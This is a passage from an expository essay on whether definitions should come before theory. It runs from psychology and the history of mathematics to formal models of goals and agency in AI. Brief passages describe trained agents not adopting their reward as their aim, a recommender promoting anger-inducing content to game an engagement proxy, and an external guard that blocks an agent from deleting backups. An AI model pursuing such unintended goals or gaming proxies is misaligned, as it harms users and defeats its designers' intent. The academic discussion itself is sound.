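| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant. Experience did not reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read over a hundred research reports as among those who had read between ten and a hundred. But the average effect was small compared with the variation between participants, whose individual differences had a standard deviation of 21 points. Eriksson also pointed out that the experiment can't show that mathematical training caused the difference, because people with science degrees differ from others in many ways.

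Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. Related studies have tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes psychological explanations more convincing. In a 2008 study by Deena Weisberg and colleagues, which Eriksson cites, it did so for people without expertise but not for neuroscientists. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result from an exercise meant to alert undergraduates to the problem: the students gave the highest ratings to good explanations without added neuroscience. So technical material may not always impress people who don't understand it.

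Eriksson's experiment tested how people react to an equation, so it can't show that any particular theory of goals is empty. It does give readers a reason to ask writers what each symbol stands for, since asking would have exposed the added sentence immediately.

Defining the symbols is not always enough to justify applying the mathematics. In 2005, the psychologists Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada claimed that people flourish if they have at least about 2.9 positive emotions for every negative one. They took the number from equations for the movement of heated fluid. *The complex dynamics of wishful thinking* (2013) criticises this work and argues that applying such equations to people needs to be justified with theoretical arguments, evidence or both. Even a perfect definition of "positive emotion" would not have shown that emotions follow these equations.

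### Unclear concepts in psychology

Some psychologists think their field has weak theories partly because researchers have not worked enough on its concepts. Anne Scheel and colleagues argue in *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* (2021) that psychologists often test a hypothesis before they have what a useful test requires, including clear concepts, valid measurements, and some knowledge of the conditions in which an effect should appear. Markus Eronen and Laura Bringmann, in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology* (2021), also attribute the weak theories partly to doubts about whether psychological measurements capture what researchers want to measure. They add that psychologists have too few well-established phenomena to explain and find it very hard to identify causes.

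Suppose two researchers want to know whether lonely people are less trusting. One measures loneliness by how many hours a day someone spends alone, and the other asks people how often they feel left out. A contented hermit would count as very lonely by the first measure but not at all lonely by the second. If only one of the studies finds that lonely people are less trusting, we can't tell whether the studies conflict or are about different things. The researchers could have saved a lot of work by thinking harder about loneliness beforehand.

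This is a good reason for clarifying concepts before an experiment, but it doesn't apply directly to proofs. An experiment on the wrong kind of loneliness uses up money and participants, whereas a theorist can change an axiom and try the proof again. Better definitions would also mainly help with only one of the three causes that Eronen and Bringmann identify, which is measurement. Psychologists would still have to find reliable phenomena and work out what causes them.

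Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin recommend a different remedy in *How Computational Modeling Can Force Theory Building in Psychological Science* (2021). They want psychologists to write formal models of their ideas, because the attempt makes them state assumptions they hadn't noticed and shows where their intuitions are wrong. They illustrate this with an offer of two 12-inch pizzas in place of one 18-inch pizza. Calculating the areas with πr² shows that the 18-inch pizza is more food, at about 254 square inches against 226 for the two smaller ones, even though two pizzas sound like more than one.

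The calculation can also show that a phrase has two senses. Someone who likes crust best should compare circumferences. The two small pizzas have about 75 inches of crust, while the large one has about 57. People who had never thought about what "more pizza" means have to choose between area and crust before they can calculate.

A critic can fairly object that the pizza example works so well because everyone already knows how to measure a pizza, while a formal model of loneliness would have to start from much less. Its author would still have to decide whether an extra hour alone always makes a person lonelier, and the hermit example shows why that decision matters. Guest and Martin's advice is compatible with clarifying concepts, but it makes writing the model part of that process.

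### Definitions at the end of the work

Immanuel Kant held in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that in philosophy a definition should come at the end of an inquiry. Philosophers start with a concept that people already have, such as justice, and they can't be sure at the beginning that an analysis of it is complete. Kant remarked that philosophy would be in a bad way if nobody could use a concept before defining it, and that lawyers were still looking for a definition of their concept of right.

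Defenders of undefined terms can't simply cite Kant in support, because he thought that mathematicians, unlike philosophers, invent their concepts by defining them, and so can and should begin with definitions. A theorist of goals works like Kant's mathematician when stipulating what G means in a proof, but like Kant's philosopher when claiming that G captures what people mean by "goal". On Kant's view, the theorist can define G at once but may need much longer to find out whether the definition was right.

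Karl Popper attached even less importance to definitions. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that a scientific definition only introduces a short expression for a longer one. "A puppy is a young dog" answers the question of what to call a young dog, and we could write "young dog" every time without losing anything we want to say. Popper also denied that science needs perfectly precise words. Geologists talk about sand dunes without deciding how high a heap of sand must be to count as one, and when they need more precision, they can specify dunes between 4 and 30 feet high.

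Popper was right that a definition adds no facts about dogs or dunes, but choosing which description to abbreviate can be difficult and important. "Computable" is in a sense just an abbreviation of a long description of what Turing's machines can do, yet mathematicians needed Turing's argument to see why that description was the right one. Popper's remark about dunes is more useful here because it suggests that scientists should make a term more precise when a problem requires it, which may be long after they start using it.

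The history of calculus supports this. Mathematicians used it successfully for more than a century before they had an exact definition of a limit. In 1758, the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut used it to calculate how Jupiter and Saturn would delay the return of Halley's comet, which orbits the Sun roughly every 76 years. His prediction of when the comet would pass closest to the Sun was off by only about a month.

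Augustin-Louis Cauchy based the calculus on limits in 1821, and Karl Weierstrass later put the definition into its modern form. For x², we choose how close the ratio 2x + o has to be to 2x, such as within 0.01. We can meet this requirement by keeping o smaller than 0.01 in size but not zero. We call 2x the limit because we can meet every such requirement, however strict. Since o is never zero, we can divide by it and no longer have to treat it as both zero and nonzero.

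It would be wrong to conclude that Berkeley's criticism was useless. According to the Mathematical Association of America, it helped to prompt Colin Maclaurin and the Bernoullis to look for firmer foundations. Vague terms also led mathematicians into errors. In 1821 Cauchy offered a proof that if we add up infinitely many continuous functions, and the sum converges everywhere, then the sum is continuous too. (Roughly, the graph of a continuous function has no jumps.) Five years later, the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel pointed out an exception:

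sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − ¼ sin 4x + …

For x between 0 and π, the sum is x/2, so it approaches π/2 as x approaches π. But at x = π every term is 0, so the sum is 0. The graph of the sum therefore jumps at π, even though the graphs of the separate terms have no jumps.

On the usual account, Cauchy's word "converges" covered two different concepts. A series may settle down at each value of x separately, or everywhere at a comparable rate. Cauchy's proof works only in the second case, now called uniform convergence. Although critics can count the error as damage from an unclear term, mathematicians found the two concepts by comparing the proof with Abel's exception, and it is hard to see how anyone could have found them by thinking about the word "converges" before trying to prove anything.

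### How a proof changed the meaning of "polyhedron"

The philosopher Imre Lakatos described a longer history of this kind in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976). A polyhedron, such as a cube or a pyramid, is roughly a solid with flat faces. In 1750 Leonhard Euler observed that if V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Cauchy gave a proof in the early nineteenth century, which we can follow with the cube:

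1. Imagine that the surface is made of rubber. Remove one face and stretch the rest flat. There is now one face fewer, so we have to show that V − E + F is 1. For the cube, 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The cube needs five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time, starting from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or one corner, two edges and one face. Neither changes the total.
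4. A single triangle is left, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The total must have been 1 ever since the surface was flat, so for the original solid it was 2.

A cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside it has twice as many corners, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. It is a solid with flat faces, so either the theorem is false or this solid isn't a polyhedron.

Lakatos tells the story as a discussion in an imaginary classroom, where one pupil defends the theorem by changing the definition of a polyhedron. If a polyhedron is a surface and not a solid, then the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other, and each satisfies Euler's formula. Lakatos called this monster-barring. It resembles Maurice's defence of his circular preferences, since a pupil could save any theorem by refusing to count the exceptions.

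Another response is to ask which step of the proof fails. If we remove a face from the outside of the hollow cube, we can stretch the outer surface flat, but the inner surface is still a closed box, so the proof fails at the first step. It fails at the same step for a square picture frame, because removing one face does not let us flatten a ring. With diagonal joints at its four corners, the frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The proof therefore leads to a new concept, a polyhedron whose surface can stretch flat once we have removed a face. The theorem holds for these polyhedra.

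Probably nobody had thought of this concept before Cauchy's proof, because there was no other reason to care about flattening polyhedra. It was also useful for more than excluding exceptions. Mathematicians later used V − E + F to classify surfaces, and found that it is 2 for any surface we can deform into a sphere and 0 for any we can deform into a ring.

Some features of the story favour the defenders. Everyone agreed that a cube is a polyhedron, and anyone could count the corners, edges and faces of a disputed solid, so people who disagreed about the definition could still agree when the formula failed. Lakatos also tidied the order of events and left much of the actual history to the footnotes. But the story is still a clear case of mathematicians starting with a definition that seemed good enough and improving it because of a proof.

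### Three versions of the rule

The rule that definitions should come first could mean several things:

- Final definitions first: before proving anything, a theorist must find a definition that will not need to change.
- Working definitions first: a theorist must say how they are using a term for now, but may revise this later.
- Public criteria for revision: a theorist must say what would show that a definition or an axiom needs changing, in a way that other people can check.

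The history of mathematics counts strongly against requiring final definitions. If mathematicians had waited for them, they would have put off the calculus until the nineteenth century and missed the proof that led them to a better concept of a polyhedron. Even Turing's definition came after others had proposed definitions and begun to prove things with them. His work supports the narrower requirement that we say exactly what we are excluding when we prove that something does not exist.

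Requiring working definitions is much more reasonable. A working definition would have ruled out Eriksson's meaningless equation and shown that the two studies of loneliness were about different things. Euler's successors could recognise the hollow cube as an exception only because they had a working definition of a polyhedron. But requiring an explicit definition of every important term is still too strict. Hilbert gave axioms for points instead of defining them, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did for preferences, and readers could work out from the axioms what they were allowed to infer. Berkeley's objection shows that these axioms must at least be consistent with each other.

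Criteria for revision distinguish the new concept of a polyhedron from Maurice's excuses. Mathematicians could point to a step in the proof that failed for the hollow cube, and anyone who doubted them could check it, whereas Maurice could only point to his own choices. Anyone could likewise use Tarski's condition for a definition of truth to reject a bad definition. But nobody in 1750 had said what would make them redefine "polyhedron". The history shows that people need such criteria when they revise a definition, but not that they need them before the first theorem.

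Ruthenis's view also fits a rule that allows revision. Ruthenis thinks the lack of formal or semi-formal definitions is the main obstacle to doing philosophy on a larger scale, and lists basic questions that agent foundations has not settled, such as whether to define agency by ideal utility maximisers or by the structure of a system. But Ruthenis also thinks people find good concepts by trying many on a wide range of examples and discarding those that fail, so the definitions would result from a good deal of research instead of preceding it.

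### A working definition of an agent

Foster's 2026 account of agency in computer science is a current example of a working definition. Foster describes an agent by a goal G, a policy generator Π that works out what to do, a memory M, and an interface E through which it acts and observes. The definition leaves much of the mathematics open, but it settles some cases. A language model that keeps nothing between requests is not an agent, because it has no memory. A robot that follows a path chosen in advance isn't one either, because it doesn't generate its own course of action. A system counts as an agent if it remembers earlier conversations, chooses its own steps towards a user's objective, and adapts when those steps go badly.

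Foster doesn't define success in achieving a goal, and whether that matters depends on what someone wants to prove. Foster makes one part of the theory exact by defining a safety envelope, a set of states the agent must never leave. The agent stays within it if every state it could reach, under any policy that Π might generate, belongs to the set. For an agent that manages a company's computers, the safe states might be those in which at least one backup of the data exists. We don't need to know when the agent has achieved its goal to ask whether it could ever delete the last backup.

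Foster acknowledges that checking every possible policy may be impossible, and recommends putting the safeguard outside the policy generator. A small separate program could block any deletion of the last backup, whatever the agent proposed. Engineers would then have to verify only that program. Such a guarantee about agents would be useful even if nobody ever agreed on a definition of a goal.

The missing definition matters more for regret, another quantity that Foster discusses. Regret is the difference V* − V^π, where V* is the value of the best possible policy and V^π is the value of the agent's own policy. Suppose a user asks for a cheap holiday somewhere beautiful. One policy finds a dull town for £300 and another finds a lovely one for £450. Until someone specifies how well each result satisfies the goal, neither policy has a definite value, so we could not use a theorem about regret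 to determine which did better.

Foster also proposes three tests for whether agency is a useful way to organise computer science. It should make problems easy to state, make them tractable, and let researchers combine agents in a principled way. Foster considers the case strongest for the first test and says the second depends on unfinished research. The third depends on an open question about which limits on budget and authority must carry over when one agent delegates a goal to another. Other researchers can check whether anyone answers that question. They will find it harder to agree on whether agency has made problems easier to state than mathematicians found it to count the edges of a hollow cube.

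## Goals as undefined terms in formal models

Foster's definition of an agent includes a goal but leaves open what counts as achieving it. Other researchers have built theories centred on goals. Some treat "goal" as an undefined term and use it to define other words, some derive goals from preferences, and some try to estimate goals from behaviour. In all of these theories, something has to be specified before the theory can be applied to a real mouse or machine.

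### A logic of goals and intentions

In 1990, the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque published a logic of intention. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel 2005) explains that they meant it as a specification for designing artificial agents, and that others have used it for industrial robots and teams of software agents. The logic's operators for belief (BEL) and goals (GOAL) are primitive, and Cohen and Levesque defined intention from them.

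They interpreted the operators with possible worlds, each a complete course of events. Suppose Rosa is going to the dentist tomorrow to have a tooth filled. Some worlds fit everything she believes, and from these she has chosen the ones she is aiming for. BEL p is true if p holds in every world that fits her beliefs, and GOAL p is true if p holds in every world she has chosen. The logic does not specify how she chooses.

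Suppose Rosa believes that the sun will rise tomorrow. Then it rises in every world that fits her beliefs. Her chosen worlds are all among these, so it rises in every chosen world, and the sunrise is one of her goals. The same is true of anything else she thinks inevitable, including her own death. The pain of the filling is also a goal, because she has chosen worlds in which the dentist fills her tooth, and she believes this will hurt.

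Cohen and Levesque accepted these results for GOAL, which they understood to cover everything an agent's choices bring with them, wanted or not. They tried to separate the filling from the pain with a further concept, the persistent goal. Rosa has a persistent goal that p if she believes p is false now, p comes true later in all her chosen worlds, and she will not drop the goal until she believes p has come true or never will. She intends an action if she has a persistent goal of having done it right after believing that she was about to do it.

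The condition about belief rules out accidents. In a story by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man who plans to kill his uncle is so agitated while driving to do it that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He has killed his uncle, but he has not carried out his intention.

Rosa's pain need not be a persistent goal. If the dentist offers her a good anaesthetic, she can drop the pain from her chosen worlds and keep the goal of getting the tooth filled, even though she has not felt any pain and does not think it impossible. But the definition depends on what Rosa actually goes on to believe. If nobody offers her an anaesthetic, and she expects pain until she feels it, the pain meets the conditions for a persistent goal. It would be better to ask whether she would drop the pain from her chosen worlds if she learned how to avoid it.

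Another repair is to change the primitives. As Creel describes, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff treated belief, desire and intention as three separate primitives. They also let an agent choose some worlds that do not fit all her beliefs, so that Rosa can believe the filling will hurt without having pain as a goal. They therefore needed extra axioms to connect intentions with beliefs and desires, whereas Cohen and Levesque could derive such connections from their definitions.

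The computer scientist Munindar Singh found further problems in the original logic. It doesn't allow anyone to intend to do the same thing twice in a row. Someone who has just knocked on a door believes that they have just knocked, but a persistent goal has to be something they believe is false. Singh also showed that one of Cohen and Levesque's theorems implies that some goals come true even if the agent never tries to achieve them. Creel responds by adding an operator for the achievement of expectations and redefining intention.

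Cohen and Levesque unintentionally made the sunrise a goal in their theory. The derivation shows where GOAL differs from the ordinary word "goal". This is a useful result from a theory with a vague primitive, although we recognise the problem only because we already know that people do not aim for the sunrise.

Hobbs and Gordon, in *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, also leave "goal" undefined and say they use axioms to limit its possible interpretations. According to their main axiom, if someone has a goal and believes something else would cause it, they normally have that cause as a goal too. Rosa wants the filling and believes a visit to the dentist will cause it, so she wants the visit. The pain is an effect of the visit and not a cause of the filling, so the axiom does not make it a goal. Cohen and Levesque's logic, by contrast, extends goals to their expected effects.

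Hobbs and Gordon then define trying, succeeding and failing. To try to reach a goal is to do something because it is a means to that goal. Suppose Pat wants to meet Chris and drives to a shop where, unknown to Pat, Chris is shopping. Pat is not trying to meet Chris, because that is not the reason for the drive. To succeed is to reach the goal as a result of trying. A student who studies for an exam, scores 0, and passes only because the professor gives everyone an A in protest has been lucky but has not succeeded.

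A weak point in the axiom about causes is the word "normally", which Hobbs and Gordon write as an extra condition called "etc". They rely on a separate method of reasoning to decide when to assume this condition holds. Without that method, we could interpret "etc" as never holding, and the axiom would exclude nothing.

In *Goals in Agent Systems*, van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008) tried to define "goal" outright. They first proposed that a goal is a mental attitude representing how an agent would prefer events to develop. They then added that the agent must have chosen to put effort into making this happen, since someone with a goal usually does more than hope. This excludes the sunrise from Rosa's goals, because she makes no effort to bring it about. The added condition fits a little awkwardly with goals that an agent has put aside for now, which they also count as goals. The definition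 is useful for classifying goals, but "mental attitude", "prefer" and "chosen" are no clearer than "goal", so it mostly replaces one undefined term with three.

### When a goal can be a reward

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. After each action the system receives a number, called a reward, under a rule the designer supplies. Training favours policies, or ways of choosing actions, that earn a higher total. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward.

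*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) replaces "goals and purposes" with a preference relation that ranks histories (sequences of observations and actions) and lotteries over them. It then identifies the axioms this relation has to satisfy for a reward to represent it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms imply a weak version of the hypothesis. They let us assign a utility to every history and reward each step by how much it increases the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened. For example, to reward someone for walking a whole coastal path, we have to remember whether they took a bus for part of it.

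For a reward that depends only on the current step, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom. It concerns what happens when we add the same first step to two histories. The preference between them must keep its direction, and its strength must be multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on the added step. (If the factor is 0, the preference becomes indifference.) Bowling and colleagues proved that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms exactly when there are a reward r and a factor γ for which

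u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t is a single step, h is the rest of the history, and u is a utility function that represents the preferences.

The axiom contains no reference to utility. If the factor is 1, for example, it only requires indifference between certain lotteries. Suppose someone has an equal chance of spending the day by the sea or at home, and will have a dull bus ride first in one of the two cases. The axiom requires them not to mind which case includes the ride, even if they much prefer the sea.

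Some simple goals fail the fifth axiom. Suppose a trainer wants a mouse to turn one way today and the other way tomorrow, in either order. After a left turn, a right turn is better than another left turn, so

r(left) + γ(left)u(right) > r(left) + γ(left)u(left).

A right turn is better after a left turn only if u(right) is greater than u(left), and a left turn is better after a right turn only if u(left) is greater than u(right). Both can't be true, so no reward for single turns can express the trainer's goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) includes an earlier proof that rewards of this kind cannot express some tasks, and it gives efficient algorithms for checking whether they can express a given task. In this case, the trainer can solve the problem by including yesterday's turn in what the mouse observes today and rewarding any turn that differs from yesterday's.

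Goals with a limit attached can fail the independence axiom instead. Suppose a courier wants to earn as much as possible while using no more than 10 litres of fuel on average, and compares three plans:

| Plan | Earnings | Fuel |
|---|---|---|
| A | £50 | 10 litres |
| B | £100 | 14 litres |
| C | £0 | 2 litres |

The courier prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. An even chance of A or C averages £25 and 6 litres, while an even chance of B or C averages £50 and 8 litres. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the courier prefers the one with B. Independence does not allow this reversal, so no utility function or reward can represent the courier's preferences.

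Bowling and colleagues conclude that such goals do not always fit their notion of goals and purposes. This narrows the word "goal" much as zoologists narrowed "fish", since most people would say the courier has a goal. But their theorem has made the dispute over the reward hypothesis more exact, because people who disagree can now say which of the five axioms they think a goal may break.

The theorem is about which goals a designer could express as rewards, and a trained system may pursue a different goal. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that an agent trained to maximise a reward often does not adopt that reward as its own aim, especially in conditions unlike those of its training. To learn what goal the system has, we would have to examine its behaviour or its internal workings.

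### Why behaviour does not fix a goal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that we cannot work out what someone values from their behaviour alone. It models a person as a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, a rule for turning any reward function into behaviour. A perfectly rational planner always selects the best action, but other planners may be forgetful, impulsive or biased. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

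Suppose Omar's alarm goes off every morning. He can get up or snooze, and he always snoozes. At least three explanations fit:

| Value of getting up | Value of snoozing | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Does whatever has the higher value |
| 0 | −1 | Does whatever has the lower value |
| 0 | 0 | Snoozes, whatever the values are |

In the first explanation, Omar likes to snooze. In the second, he would rather get up but always does the opposite of what he values. In the third, he does not care and snoozes out of habit. Observing him on more mornings would not help us choose between these explanations, because all three predict the same behaviour. Any reward function can fit any behaviour, since the planner might ignore the reward function.

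We can read this as an application of Padoa's method for showing that a term can't be defined from others. We treat "gets up" and "snoozes" as words we already understand, and our only axiom is that the planner turns Omar's reward function into what he does. The three explanations are models of this axiom that agree on his behaviour but differ on his reward function, so his behaviour does not define his reward function. If we add the axiom that Omar always does whatever has the strictly higher value, only the first explanation satisfies both axioms. We then know that snoozing has a higher value than getting up, but not whether that value is 1 or 5. Economists who infer preferences from choices rely on an axiom of this kind.

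Preferring the simplest explanation does not let us avoid such an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. We can add two short instructions to the shortest program that produces any pair fitting Omar's behaviour. The first applies the planner to the reward function, which gives the behaviour itself. The second makes a new planner that always behaves this way and a new reward function that values everything equally. This new pair is the third explanation, which attributes no values to Omar. Its program is only slightly longer than the shortest possible one, so it is always among the simplest explanations.

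Even if we prefer simple explanations of behaviour, we cannot tell whether someone wants a thing or its opposite. We can take any explanation we find reasonable and negate both its reward function and its planner. The new explanation predicts the same behaviour, and its program is hardly any longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that reasonable explanations are much more complicated than these empty ones. In one experiment they discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a person's planner would have to include the size of every bias like this one.

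The proofs depend on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages in which steps such as reversing a sign take few instructions. This restriction seems fair, since a language built around the answer would already contain the assumption that simplicity was supposed to replace.

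People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Evidence other than behaviour, such as a machine's program, might also help, but someone reading the program would still need some way to decide which part of it was the reward function.

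### A measure of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by assuming a particular family of planners. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to a system to the extent that this helps us predict what the system does. The paper's measure compares predictions based on a goal with random guesses.

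Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. It can smell where the cheese is, and it goes towards it 80% of the time. We propose that it is maximising a utility function U, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The mouse may be a poor maximiser, so we need predictions for every level of success. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random behaviour that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything else about the mouse. The predicted probability of an action d in a situation s is then

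π_β(d | s) = exp(β × EU(d, s)) / (sum of the same expression over all the actions),

where EU(d, s) is the expected utility of the action. If β is 0, the prediction is completely random, and as β increases, the prediction favours better actions more strongly. For one decision with n options, the measure is

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ln π_β(D | S) − ln(1/n)].

Here π is the mouse's actual behaviour, D is its choice, S is where the cheese is, and E_π is the average when the mouse follows π. For a series of decisions, we add up the differences inside the brackets. MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness", where entropy is a measure of randomness.

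The best value of β for our mouse predicts that it will go towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. For random guesses it is ln ½, or about −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that turns at random scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. Armstrong and Mindermann described this sign reversal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for behaviour that does worse than chance. Multiplying the utility function by a nonzero constant or adding a constant to it does not change the score, as we would hope, since utilities have no natural unit or zero.

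To use the measure, we have to supply three things:

- the variables that count as decisions, and those that the system might be trying to affect
- a utility function, or a set of them to search for the one with the highest score
- access to the environment, so that we can find out what other behaviour would lead to

The choice of variables matters most. If the mouse's own turns are among the variables it might be trying to affect, then any fixed pattern of turns gets the maximum score, for the same reason that any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by excluding the turns from these variables. But if we leave out something the mouse cares about, the score may be misleadingly low.

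One test of the measure used a simulated agent that crosses a small grid to reach a goal, while wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. The score fell as the agent's behaviour became more random. Enlarging the goal from one square to four also lowered the agent's score for that goal, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming for it. A search for the utility function with the highest score still gave a high result. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if it wanted only those, although its reward was the same for the others.

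They also proved a theorem that resembles the one about K in the small theory of the mouse. If a system's choices affect a target only through something in between, its behaviour is at least as goal-directed towards the thing in between as towards the target. Suppose a mouse's turn affects whether it eats tonight only by determining which room it is in at noon. Then it must seem to be aiming for the room at least as much as for dinner. This lets researchers find evidence of distant goals without waiting for the distant future. It also means the measure cannot distinguish an end from a means of this kind.

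Rajcic and Søgaard object that the measure gives odd results when the mouse cannot influence the outcome. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse searching for cheese behaves no differently from one wandering about. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, every turn is optimal for a mouse that wants to reach the black hole. The formula gives 0 in both cases, since all the actions have the same expected utility and every β predicts random behaviour. They argue that 0 is also the highest possible score in the empty maze, so all behaviour there is equally goal-directed. This objection is much weaker if we follow MacDermott and colleagues in treating the score as the amount of evidence for a goal, because a hungry mouse in an empty maze gives us no evidence either way.

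The objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse searching for cheese might be aware only of looking for something yellow. If the cheese is the only yellow thing in the maze, "gets the cheese" and "gets something yellow" receive the same score whatever the mouse does. We could separate them by adding a lemon, but other descriptions would still fit, and an experimenter can rule out only the ones they have thought of.

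Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that compete for the same cheese and can watch each other. If one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best move depends on which is true. The measure does not cover this case because it treats everything around a single agent as a matter of chance. Methods from game theory cover it, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

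A system can also score low because it lacks ability rather than interest. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 proposal by Tom Everitt, who helped develop the measure, and other colleagues. Everitt's group first tests what a system can do, then works out how it would behave if it used those abilities as well as possible. On this approach, a weak climber who goes as high as she can would count as more goal-directed than a strong one who gives up halfway, even if both reach the same height.

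Other researchers look for goals inside the system. To test this idea, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different settings can produce the same behaviour. They concede that the classifier may be at fault, though a second type of classifier also failed. The experiment is weak evidence about larger systems, and sorting data into two classes is a very limited example of having a goal.

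### Goals without a settled definition

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks utility functions may be the wrong starting point. In the 2026 essay *On Goal-Models*, he proposes that a goal is the same kind of thing as a world-model, but represents how an agent wants the world to be rather than how the agent thinks it is. He calls the idea "fairly inchoate, since I don't actually know what a world-model is".

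Ngo's main example is someone who wants to build a great cathedral. A utility function would have to give a number to every possible cathedral and to gambles between them. Ngo doubts that architects have anything like this in mind. They keep changing the design to bring it closer to an ideal in which the parts fit together. A guided rocket similarly corrects its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss by various distances. Making corrections toward a goal works less well for a student who wants to run a large company one day. The student is still too far from the goal to make such corrections, and has to choose between whole plans by their chances of success.

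One reader answered with an example that is already exact. Programmers can train a system to predict what happens in recorded games, then have it play the moves it predicts for a player who eventually wins. The system plays fairly well without a utility function, but it can confuse causes with effects. If players in the recordings start showing off once they are far ahead, the system may show off before it is ahead, because showing off is associated with winning. So we can build and study one kind of goal-model before settling what a world-model is in general. Ngo wants more, because he thinks a definition based only on predictions would miss how the parts of a world-model come to agree.

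Levine, whose September 2026 survey invites mathematicians to work on AI safety, also treats the definitions of "goal" and "belief" as still to be found, and describes two ways to begin. One uses a utility function, and the other, from theoretical neuroscience, represents a goal as a probability distribution over what the agent would like to observe. For example, a creature that gives a high probability to a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. We can translate between the two approaches by taking the logarithm of each probability as a utility. The second approach also gives the agent a direct reason to seek information, whereas an agent with a utility function seeks information only if it helps with something else.

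If we know an agent's goal, we can often work out its beliefs. Suppose an AI system chooses between two drugs and wants to cure as many patients as possible. It believes that an antibiotic cures 80% of bacterial infections and no viral ones, and that the other drug works only on viral infections. We vary the proportion of infections that are bacterial, tell the system each value, and find that it switches drugs at one third. At that point the two drugs must seem equally good to it. The antibiotic would cure ⅓ × 80% of all patients, so the system must believe that the other drug cures 40% of viral infections, since ⅔ × 40% is the same number.

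Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that extends this method. If an agent makes nearly the best possible choices under many such changes, its behaviour determines an approximate model of the causes that matter to its goal. But we have to know the goal first. A mouse that turns left may want the cheese and believe it is on the left, or want to avoid the cheese and believe it is on the right. Levine notes that without further assumptions, we cannot infer both the mouse's goal and its beliefs from its behaviour.

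Researchers can still make some measurements without a definition. Levine's example is an AI system's time horizon. If a system completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, its time horizon is one hour. On a set of software tasks, the time horizon had reached about sixteen hours by May 2026. Researchers can measure this without knowing whether the system has a goal of its own, because they choose the tasks and can check the results. Levine also gives an example of how such a measurement can go wrong. Suppose a company wants its recommendation system to benefit users but never defines "benefit", and measures success by how long people stay on the site. Content that makes users angry or anxious may then score well because it keeps their attention.

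## Agents and their boundaries as undefined terms

Anyone measuring a mouse's goals must first specify where the mouse ends and the maze begins. Most formal models of agents include this boundary in their starting definitions. At each step, the agent receives an observation from its environment and uses its policy to choose an action. The environment is whatever supplies the observations. These definitions don't explain why one part of the world is the agent and the rest is its environment.

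The picture doesn't distinguish the agent from its environment. Like the mouse, the maze receives inputs (the mouse's turns) and has a rule for turning them into outputs (what the mouse sees and smells next). If we swap the words "action" and "observation", the maze becomes an agent and the mouse its environment. By Hilbert's method of reinterpretation, the maze is as good a model of the theory as the mouse.

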